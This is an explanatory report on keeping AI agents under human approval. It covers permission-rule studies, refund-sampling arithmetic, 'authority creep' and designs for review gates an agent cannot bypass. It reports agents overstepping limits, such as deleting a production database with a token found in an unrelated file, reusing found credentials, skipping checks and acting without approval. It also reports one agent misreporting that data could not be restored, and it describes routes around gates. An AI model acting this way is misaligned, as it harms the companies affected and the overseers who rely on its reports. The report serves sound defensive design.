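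Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had allowed eight actions beforehand and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for the participant to decide. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

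| | Person decides every action | Model sorts actions first | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over the whole session.

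Participants rarely used the rules to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. In total, 148 actions went ahead, and participants had individually approved about 90% of them.

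The experiment is weak evidence against bulk acceptance. Only 15 overreaching actions were covered by an "allow" rule, though all of them ran without anyone seeing them. Most of the failures came from individual prompts, and banning standing permissions would not prevent those.

It is unclear why people with rules approved more. Part of the difference could come from who answered the prompts, because participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because about 60% of all overreaching actions, with or without a prompt, went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Perhaps writing "ask me first" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

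Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because participants didn't know what the assistant would do. A rule against all spending would have blocked a ride to the airport that they needed. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise found the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. But no task in Yan's experiment required private data, so "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking any task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private data.

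Before the simulated day, participants said what the assistant should do in several example cases. When an action they had said it should never take later reached them through an "ask" rule, they approved it 24 of 56 times.

The setting limits how far the results apply to real work. The day was scripted, the money and messages were not real, and participants took about 11 minutes on average. They had little time to tire of prompts, whereas a developer may face hundreds in a session, which could be why so many Claude Code users write allow rules. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had finished. That probably didn't produce the result, since the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the people originally assigned.

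Even a firm rule works only if software recognises the actions the rule covers. Yan tested this separately, using a language model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. With simulated "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but the software then stopped or queried 7% of the other tools unnecessarily, up from 4%.

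Narrower rules might help. Yan suggests that if someone repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed systems for user permissions with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, so products have no standard solution to adopt.

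### A batch of 40 refunds

The refund supervisor's 40 large requests show what an accept-all button costs. Suppose 2% of such requests are bad, meaning that the company should not pay them, and that each is bad independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are good is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times. The chance of at least one bad request is therefore

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

A supervisor who accepts the whole batch every day will approve at least one bad refund on more than half of all days.

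Suppose the supervisor opens five of the 40 requests at random and accepts all 40 if those five look fine. If the batch contains one bad request, the supervisor has a one in eight chance of opening it, but might not recognise it as bad. The best-informed reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues stopped about three-quarters of unsafe requests. At that rate, the chance of catching the bad request would be below one in ten. Even a reviewer who recognised every bad request would have to open 36 of the 40 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

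Over ten working days, 400 large requests would include about eight bad ones. The supervisor would open 50 of the 400 and find one of the eight on average. The other seven, each worth more than $500, would cost the company over $3,500.

Sampling is much better at detecting widespread problems. If a software fault makes ten of the 40 requests bad on the same day, a supervisor who opens five at random has about a 78% chance of finding at least one. The supervisor can then hold the whole batch and read the rest. Sampling also gives the retailer a sense of the general error rate. Over 20 days the supervisor would open 100 requests and, if 2% of requests are bad, have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. The retailer can therefore use sampling to judge whether the agent is working well, even though it misses most individual mistakes.

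These benefits depend on choosing the sample at random. If the supervisor always opens only the first five requests in the queue, they will never find a bad request further down.

### When is approving in bulk defensible?

Reviewing all 400 of the agent's daily refunds would take a person nearly four hours at about 33 seconds each, the median time for Hossain and colleagues' clearest interface. Customers would wait longer for small refunds, and approval fatigue would probably set in. Carefully reviewing a random sample may well protect the company better than only nominally reviewing every refund.

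The same argument is weak for the 40 large requests, which would take about 22 minutes a day to check. Opening only five of them saves roughly 19 minutes a day, or a little over three hours across ten days. In the example above, the company pays more than $3,500 in bad refunds to save that time. Real refunds may take longer to check than the requests in the study, but they would have to take much longer before the time saved was worth more than the money lost.

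Reviewing many changes together can also give the reviewer better information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent works without asking about each command. At the end, the user sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and can accept or discard the result. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user when the agent tries to access a sensitive file, and refuses if nobody answers.

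On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. Another 11 tasks each included an ordinary-looking command that secretly deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but YoloFS still held the changes for the user to reject. In one of these three, a script had copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder.

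An automated program stood in for the user, so it is unknown whether real users would have rejected them. The projects in the 11 tasks also had at most 41 lines of code, so there was little to review. A longer session could produce a list of changes so long that users accept it without reading it, much as they do with prompts.

Bulk approval is easiest to defend when the actions are similar enough that a sample shows what the rest are like, someone can reverse them, a cap limits the total loss, and a person actually checks a random sample. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the problem in time. In the reports of file damage where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, and about one user in ten discovered the harm only later.

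The 360 small refunds nearly meet these conditions, but they are hard to reverse, so the cap matters more. The retailer could limit automatic payments to returns that the warehouse has scanned, cap the daily total, and have the supervisor read a random sample before payment. Once the agent reached the daily cap, further refunds would wait for a person to approve them. The cap would also limit the damage if someone split a large refund into several small ones.

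The 40 large refunds are different because company policy requires a person to approve each one. If the supervisor opens five and accepts all 40, the log will record 40 human approvals, though nobody read 35 of the requests. The supervisor has then skipped the required review for those 35, even if every refund turns out to be correct. Only whoever is responsible for the refund policy can decide that some of these requests don't need to be read, by raising the $500 threshold or allowing sampling.

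## How agents come to hold authority nobody granted

A supervisor who approves 35 large refunds a day without reading them is in effect letting the agent decide them, though nobody responsible for the refund policy chose this. This is an example of authority creep, in which an agent comes to decide or do more even though nobody entitled to extend its authority has decided that it should. Unlike overreach, which is a single action, authority creep changes where the boundary lies in practice. People often discover the change only when an overreaching action does damage.

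An agent can gain authority nobody granted through leftover permissions, borrowed credentials, vague requests, past approvals, or advice that people have stopped questioning. Each step can look reasonable at the time and usually saves somebody work.

### A token left in a file

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

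To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that gives access to whoever presents it. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the database was gone. The backups seemed to have been deleted too.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

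Nobody at PocketOS had decided that an agent could delete the database. Crane says the company did not know the token allowed this and would never have stored it if it had known. He says every Railway token carries full access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the "path of least resistance" led to one with more access than the work required.

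Both men may be partly right. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited by where they work, such as in one project or environment. Only the option for third-party apps limits what kind of action a token allows. A developer who wanted a token only for domain changes may not have had an obvious way to get one.

The token's excess access was only part of the problem, because nobody had given the agent that token. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, searched configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. A token found this way may belong to a different task, and whoever created it has not agreed to the new use.

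When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a rule against destructive actions the user had not requested. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of what led to its action, though news reports called this one a confession. But Crane says the agent's instructions did include rules against unrequested destructive actions, and these did not prevent the deletion.

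An employee or contractor with the same token could have done the same damage, so a legal commentary on Mondaq treats the incident as an ordinary failure of access control. But an employee who needed access would probably have asked a colleague for it. Abdelwahab adds that a person knows why they are running a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A forgotten token is therefore riskier on a machine where an agent is working than on one that only people use.

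Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) links the change to this incident. This recovery period makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful, but a token created for domain changes can still start one.

Permission rules, like tokens, can remain active after they are no longer needed. A broad allow rule that a developer adds for convenience stays in force until someone removes it, and nobody has a particular reason to check it.

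### Inheriting an engineer's access at Amazon

An agent that runs with its user's credentials doesn't have to search for any. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that this kind of access had contributed to a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud company. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

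According to Futurism, employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers had not asked a second person to approve the changes, although this was the usual practice. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

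Amazon rejected this account. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions. No customer had contacted the company about it, Amazon said, and it called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected".

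Amazon cited the broad role as a reason not to blame AI, but the role also shows authority creep. The engineer had more access than anyone expected, so an agent working through the same role did too. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused that role. If the newspaper's sources are correct, though, the idea of deleting the environment came from Kiro. Amazon did not say in its reply whether the engineer had approved that step or had changed the default that makes Kiro ask first.

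After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. This matters because a colleague might approve an engineer's access without knowing that an agent will later use it.

Giving agents their own accounts would address this more directly. In an international statement on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include least privilege and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent with its own limited account doesn't inherit an engineer's excess permissions, and anyone reading the log can tell whether the agent or the engineer acted.

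### Did Amazon require senior engineers to sign off?

A separate dispute began in March 2026, after failures of Amazon's shopping site and app. More than 22,000 users reported one of the failures on an outage tracker. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts what the Financial Times found in internal documents. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. A briefing for a meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked partly to such changes.

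News outlets reported the sign-off rule as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* called it a new requirement on top of Amazon's standard code reviews. But Amazon told Rogelberg that it did not require junior and mid-level engineers to get this approval. In a later statement, it denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

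The briefing changed before the meeting. The Financial Times saw two versions, and Fortune (2026) reports that only the earlier one mentioned "GenAI-assisted changes". Someone may have removed the finding because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, and we can't tell which from the deletion alone.

It is unclear from the public evidence whether the sign-off rule ever took effect. Treadwell may, for example, have proposed it without Amazon adopting it. It would be a mistake to cite the rule as an established control, or to confuse it with the peer review that Amazon confirms AWS introduced after the December outage.

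### Reading too much into a request

A person who asks for a result hasn't necessarily approved every way of achieving it. Anthropic has published several cases adapted from its incident log in which an agent filled the gap for itself:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
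- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.
- A command to release new software failed a preliminary check. The agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the check.

In all of these cases, a user had made a real request and the agent was trying to fulfil it. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and says it can be hard to catch because it resembles reasonable problem-solving. The published cases don't show how often it happens, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate what its auto mode should block and didn't say how many incidents there were or how many sessions they came from.

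Delegation between agents can hide that a task has grown beyond what the user asked for. When one Claude Code agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user. Suppose the user says "clean up" and the first agent passes this on as "delete every old branch on the server." The second agent now has an explicit instruction that no person gave. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the software can still compare it with the user's own words.

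Agents can also treat a request for information as permission to act. In March 2026, The Information reported that a software engineer at Meta had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent did so and then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, reported that only the engineer was meant to see the answer. The agent could post to the forum, but the engineer's request for analysis did not give it permission to do so.

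### One approval as a precedent

Suppose a loyal customer returns a camera two weeks after the deadline, and the supervisor approves the $740 refund as a favour. The next day, the refund agent receives a late return from someone else. The earlier approval is still in its working notes, so the agent treats that one exception as a policy and tells the second customer that late returns are fine.

An agent that treats past approvals as permission for similar requests is not in the same position as one whose supervisor clicked "don't ask again", because the supervisor never chose to approve future cases. An approval depends on circumstances that the log may not contain, such as the customer's history or the supervisor's mood. If the agent looks only at the tool and the amount, two requests can seem identical when the supervisor would have treated them differently.

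Software that checks agents can make the same error. Anthropic commented that "one approval isn't a pattern" after finding that its auto-mode classifier had allowed some dangerous actions partly because the user had approved something similar earlier in the session.

A long series of approvals is better evidence of what a supervisor wants than a single approval, but it doesn't change the policy either. If the supervisor approves 50 late returns, the retailer has a good reason to consider a rule for late returns. Someone still has to decide what that rule should be, including how late a return can be.

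### When advice becomes the decision

The answer that Meta's agent posted was wrong, but it caused harm only because another employee followed it. That gave engineers access to company and user data they had no permission to see. According to Futurism, the exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have made other checks.

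Meta is right that the agent did not change any access settings, but limiting an agent to advice protects a system only if people examine the advice before acting on it. In the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledged in March, an engineer similarly followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Neither of these isolated incidents shows that employees at Meta or Amazon habitually do what an agent suggests. An Australian welfare programme that predates language-model agents gives a much fuller picture of what happens when a computer's suggestion replaces a decision.

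Australia's welfare agency had long compared the annual income in people's tax records with the fortnightly income they reported while receiving benefits. A mismatch gave an officer a reason to investigate, for instance by getting payslips from an employer. Officers handled roughly 20,000 cases a year. Starting in 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government removed most of this work. The agency asked people to explain the mismatch, and if they did not, software generally spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the agency was starting about 20,000 cases a week.

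The calculation was often wrong because many people on benefits have irregular incomes. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden earnings throughout the months when they had none. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

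In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had doubted as early as 2014 whether this use of averaging was lawful.

Robodebt came about because ministers and senior officials chose to automate the process, not because officers gradually lost the habit of checking. It still fits the definition of authority creep, because they had no legal power to treat an average as proof of a debt, and a decision from the top of an organisation doesn't create authority that the organisation lacks.

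### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People reasonably give more freedom to a tool they have come to know, so not all growth in an agent's independence is creep. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

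Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people keep supervising the agent as they gain experience, but move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. People who approve every action automatically can't refuse a bad one at the prompt and can only interrupt it, so more interruptions may partly reflect fewer refusals. Users who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more confident programmers from the start. The data do not show whether people interrupted in time or how many harmful actions they missed.

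Interrupting an agent is useful when it is slowly rewriting a file in the wrong way, because the user can stop it and undo the changes. Interrupting would hardly have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, and it can't bring back a refund after the money has left. A person has to decide on such actions beforehand.

It also matters whose authority the user is handing over. A programmer on a personal project can let an agent do almost anything, since any loss would be their own. After 750 uneventful sessions, an engineer has good evidence about how the agent behaves, but no more right than before to let it change the company's production database.

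### Raising the refund limit from $500 to $2,000

Suppose the refund agent has run for a year without a known error, and the limit for automatic refunds then rises from $500 to $2,000. Whether this is authority creep or earned trust depends on who decided to raise the limit, on what evidence, and whether the new permission expires.

Whether an increase in an agent's authority counts as creep depends on who decided it. A developer who raises the agent's refund limit because the supervisor always seems to click "approve" is causing creep, even if the agent's record is excellent. The same increase is legitimate if it comes from the finance director who owns the refund policy, even if the decision turns out badly.

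| How the limit reached $2,000 | Authorised? | Supported by evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director raises it for six months after an independent check of larger refunds | Yes | Yes |
| The finance director raises it because nobody has complained | Yes | No |
| A developer raises it after seeing the results of the independent check | No | Yes |
| The finance director raises it for December and nobody lowers it afterwards | Only in December | Depends on why it was raised |

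A year without errors may be weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Suppose 30 of the 40 large requests each day are for $2,000 or less, and 2% of them are bad, as in the earlier example. That makes 10,950 requests a year, of which about 219 are bad. If the supervisor refused all 219, the company's accounts would show no errors. That record would depend on the supervisor's review as well as the agent's work, and raising the limit would remove that review.

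The retailer would then pay all 219 bad refunds, which would cost it more than $109,000 a year. At 33 seconds a request, it would save about 100 hours of the supervisor's time, so each hour saved would cost over $1,000.

The about 131,000 automatic refunds below $500 made during the year don't supply the missing evidence, because errors in them are known only if someone looked. Larger refunds may also attract different kinds of fraud, particularly once customers learn that requests below $2,000 go through without review.

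Better evidence would come from the requests the change affects. The retailer could take a random sample of the agent's proposals between $500 and $2,000 and have someone assess them without seeing what the supervisor decided. If none of 300 sampled proposals were bad, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the true rate of bad proposals was below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean over 100 bad refunds a year, so the finance director might want a larger sample or a smaller increase.

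An end date on a permission is useful because the evidence for the permission goes out of date. If the retailer replaced the underlying model in August, most of the year's record comes from the old model. Fraud also changes, and the people who remember why the limit went up leave. With an end date, the limit falls back to $500 unless the finance director renews the permission. Without one, somebody has to notice that the permission is no longer justified, and nobody at PocketOS noticed the token.

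In ordinary workplaces, a new employee gradually handles larger refunds, often without a formal decision, and most managers would call that normal. The manager usually talks to the employee, sees some of the work and can tell when the job has changed. An employee who is unsure whether a refund is theirs to approve can also ask. The agent, however, handles 400 requests a day, and a change to one number in its settings applies to all of them at once.

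If every small permission expired each month, however, the finance director would face a queue of renewals and might start approving them without reading them, which would recreate the original problem. It makes more sense to set end dates only for permissions that could do serious harm, such as a higher refund limit or a token that can delete a database, and to let the permission to look up an order continue indefinitely.

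## Building a review step that an agent cannot go around

The researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her email in early 2026 had told it to "confirm before acting", according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* But this instruction, like the stop commands she sent later, was only text, and no software required her approval before the agent could delete anything.

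UT Austin's course slides, *Authorization you build*, describe a similar failure from July 2025. SaaStr, a community for software founders, was nine days into building an app on the coding platform Replit and had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen. The agent changed the live database anyway and wiped records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. According to the slides, one credential worked for both the test and live databases, and no person saw the exact change before it ran.

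Instructions like these are still worth giving, because they make unwanted actions less likely. But a required review also needs software that makes the action impossible until a person has approved it.

### Put the gate where the effect happens

A check on one tool fails if the agent can produce the same effect in another way. The check therefore belongs outside the model, as close as possible to the point where money moves or data changes.

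A gate in the harness is outside the model, but it checks only the calls that pass through the harness. UT Austin warns that when a program contacts an outside service directly, the harness's permission rules do not apply. If the program runs unattended, there is also nobody to answer a permission prompt. If the refund agent can run scripts on a machine that stores the payment key, a gate on its refund tool covers only one way it could send money.

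*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the agent has no credentials to make changes and can only submit proposals. Software turns each proposal into a contract that states the target, the change, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and how to undo it. A component called the airlock checks the contract, collects any required approvals and signs a certificate. A separate broker verifies the certificate and makes the change with its own credentials.

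This holds only if the target system accepts changes only from the broker, as He and Yu state in their assumptions. A single forgotten key, like the token PocketOS left in a file, would let an agent bypass the broker. Much of the work of installing a gate is therefore finding and cancelling old credentials.

### Tie approval to the effect

Suppose a company requires approval before its agent emails anyone outside the company. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the agent might add an outsider to a meeting instead. The calendar then sends that person an invitation with the meeting details, and the email rule never applies. The agent might do this without trying to evade the rule, since a meeting may be a sensible way to do its task.

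Tallam attaches the approval requirement to a capability, which is a permission to produce a certain kind of effect. Emailing an outsider and inviting one to a meeting both need the capability to send information outside, so both require a person's approval. The retailer could treat paying out value the same way, so that one rule covers refunds, store credit and any other tool that gives a customer something worth money.

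He and Yu also look at what an action would do, but they grade it. Their software scores each contract C by adding up five weighted risks:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

Each action's score combines five weighted factors: how much the action affects (B), the extra privileges it needs (P), the sensitivity of the data (D), how hard the action is to reverse (I), and how uncertain the evidence is (U). Engineers tune the weights by replaying past incidents. Actions with higher scores go through more checks. Restarting a service that stores no data needs only an automatic policy check, while changing a firewall rule or exporting logs needs several automated validators and the signatures of human operators. Agents may never delete audit logs on their own.

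A weighted sum can be low even when one risk is serious, if the other risks are small. The $740 refund affects one customer, needs no new privileges and exposes little data, so it could score low even though the retailer would struggle to get the money back. Under He and Yu's approach, an institution can impose stricter checks on a whole class of actions, whatever their score. Institutions should use a rule of this kind to require review, and use the score only to add checks.

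### Keep the agent and the requester out of the approval

An agent that can edit its own permissions or use its approver's login may be able to remove the review or complete it alone. The retailer should keep the gate's settings on a server the agent cannot write to, and the supervisor should approve refunds through a separate login that is never stored on the agent's machine. In He and Yu's design, each approval is a digital signature. An agent could copy an old signature but could not produce a new one without the approver's private key. That protection is lost if the key is stored on the laptop where the agent is working.

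The person who requests an action should not also approve it. To enforce this separation of duties, the gate has to record who started the task, even when the request has passed through two or three agents. If it recorded only the last agent, a supervisor could start a refund through one agent and approve it as if it were someone else's.

When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, a developer who asked the agent to open a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) could not approve that request. The agent could also push code only to branches it had created, so it could not change the main version directly. GitHub may have changed these rules since then.

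GitHub can enforce this separation because code must pass through its servers before it joins the shared project. But the rule works only if the project requires an approval before merging, and GitHub can't make the second developer read the code.

### Approve one exact action, once

An approval can remain valid after the facts that justified it have changed, or end up attached to an action the reviewer never saw. The remedy is to limit each approval to one exact action, one use and a short time.

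UT Austin shows how to tie an approval to one exact action in a few lines of code. The software writes out the proposed action in full and computes a digest, a short string that changes if anything in the action changes. The approval contains that digest, the approver's authenticated identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away, and a random number that the system accepts only once. Before carrying out the action, the software computes the digest again and compares it with the one in the approval. If the agent has changed the amount from $740 to $840, the digests differ and the approval is invalid.

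The conditions behind an approval can change even when the action stays the same. In the slides' example, a teacher approves a make-up quiz for one student on the understanding that nobody has attempted it and it isn't yet published. The software checks both conditions again just before it publishes the quiz. If either has changed, it stops and prepares a new request instead of relying on the old approval.

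He and Yu have approvers sign a digest of the evidence as well as the contract. Someone who later questions a firewall change can see which measurements and incident report the approver had. The signature shows that nobody altered the evidence afterwards, but He and Yu acknowledge that false data from an authorised source would pass.

Deciding how much an approval should cover takes some judgment. In one of the UT Austin exercises, an agent is about to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after the approval. A single correction cancels an approval that covers the whole list, but approving each grade separately means 120 prompts, and the teacher will soon want an accept-all button. A reasonable compromise is to cancel the approval but show the teacher only what changed. For a refund, the approval should cover the order, customer, amount and receiving account, but the wording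 of the accompanying email can change without another review.

### Give delegated agents less authority, never more

When one agent passes work to another, the second may hold permissions that nobody in the chain meant to give it. Tallam prevents this through attenuation, the principle that an agent can delegate no more authority than it has.

Let K₀ be the set of permissions held by the person who starts the task, K₁ the set passed to the first agent, and so on to Kₙ for the agent that finally acts. Attenuation requires each set to lie within the one before:

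Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

Every permission also has an expiry time, which a delegation can bring forward but not push back. At the moment of action, the software removes the expired permissions from each set and takes what the remaining sets have in common. If K′ᵢ is the unexpired part of Kᵢ, the effective authority is

K\* = K′₀ ∩ K′₁ ∩ … ∩ K′ₙ

Suppose the refund supervisor starts a task, and the refund agent asks a second agent to check photographs of receipts.

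| | Permissions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Read orders, read messages, propose refunds, issue store credit | 18:00 |
| Refund agent | Read orders, read messages, propose refunds | 17:00 |
| Receipt agent | Read orders, read messages | 17:00 for orders, 14:00 for messages |

At 13:00, the three sets share two permissions, so the receipt agent can read orders and messages. At 15:00 its access to messages has expired, and it can only read orders:

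{orders, messages, refunds, credit} ∩ {orders, messages, refunds} ∩ {orders} = {orders}

Suppose a configuration mistake also gives the receipt agent permission to issue store credit. The supervisor has that permission but the refund agent does not, so the intersection excludes it. Tallam's software would in fact reject the delegation as invalid before the receipt agent started work.

If every delegation follows the rule, each set of permissions lies inside the previous one, and the intersection is the last set. Computing the whole intersection guards against a step that broke the rule. When permissions have limits, the lower limit should apply. For example, "refund up to $500" and "refund up to $200" look like different permissions, but both allow payments up to $200.

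A weakness of Tallam's scheme is that it records the authority each person or agent held at the time of the delegation and ignores later changes. If the finance director removes the supervisor's authority at 14:00, the chain created that morning still includes that authority until the chain expires. Short expiry times reduce this problem, and Tallam forbids delegations with no end date. A long task has to renew its permissions at intervals, and each renewal leaves a record.

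He and Yu offer a faster remedy. Each of their certificates contains a number that identifies the current revocation period. To withdraw authority in an emergency, an administrator raises the number, and the broker refuses every unused certificate from an earlier period. In their prototype, the new number reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. A withdrawal can't undo an action the broker has already carried out.

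Attenuation limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't show that a person has reviewed any particular action. The refund agent may be entitled to propose the $740 payment, but the payment still has to wait for the supervisor. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

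### Refuse when there is no answer

If an approval system crashes and the agent carries on, the crash has the same effect as an approval. A gate should therefore fail closed, treating silence, a timeout or an error as a refusal. Slides from UT Austin say that "operator unavailable" should never become implied permission. They also recommend that a blocked action return the reason for the block, the current state of the system and a prepared new request, so that whoever picks it up can decide quickly.

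He and Yu's broker refuses high-stakes actions when it can't obtain current revocation information. The permission software in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asks the user when a rule is missing or when its classifier fails or is unsure. Tallam's default is also to refuse, but for low-stakes actions Tallam lets some checks finish after the action has started and undoes the action if they fail. That would be a poor choice for refunds, because the retailer can't simply take the money back.

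Errors need different handling once the payment request has left the gate. If the payment company doesn't reply, the money may have moved, so recording a refusal would be a guess. Giving each payment a unique number solves most of this problem. The gate can use it to check the payment's status before trying again, and a second attempt with the same number won't pay the customer twice.

### Switch off bulk acceptance on the server

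For protected actions, the server should refuse any message that approves more than one action. Hiding an accept-all button isn't enough, because another screen or program could still send the server a list of approvals. The server should also ignore saved allow rules and permission modes that would skip the review. Claude Code's ask rules work similarly, since they take effect before the permission mode does.

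Tying each approval to exact content doesn't prevent bulk approval on its own. An interface could turn one click into 40 separate approvals, each with the correct digest, and nothing in the log would look wrong. The server can make that harder by issuing the single-use number for a refund only when the supervisor opens that refund. Even then, the server can't guarantee careful review, because a supervisor can open 40 requests in quick succession and approve each without reading it.

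### The refund gate, step by step

These controls fit into a short program. In this version, "payout" means anything that gives a customer value, including store credit.

```
when the agent proposes action A:
    if A needs a permission outside the unexpired chain: refuse
    look up A's effects in a list the agent cannot edit
    needs_review = (effects unknown)

    if A is a payout:
        total = customer's unreviewed payouts in the last 30 days,
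                finished or pending, plus A
        record A as pending
        if total > $500: needs_review = yes

    if needs_review:
        save A and the facts behind it, then ask a reviewer
        refuse if nobody approves in time
        refuse if the approver lacks authority or made the request
        refuse if the approval is used, expired or for other content
        refuse if the facts have changed
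        mark the approval as used

    carry out the saved action and log the result

on any error before the action starts: refuse
on any refusal: remove A from the pending payouts
```

For example, the agent proposes the $740 refund for the camera at 14:00, and the gate holds it because the total is above $500. The gate saves the order, customer, amount and card, and records that the warehouse has scanned the returned camera and that nobody has refunded the order. The supervisor approves the request at 14:10. The gate then checks that the supervisor didn't start the request, that the saved action hasn't changed and that both recorded facts are still true. If so, it pays the customer and marks the approval as used. If a colleague had refunded the order by hand at 14:05, this check would have stopped a second payment.

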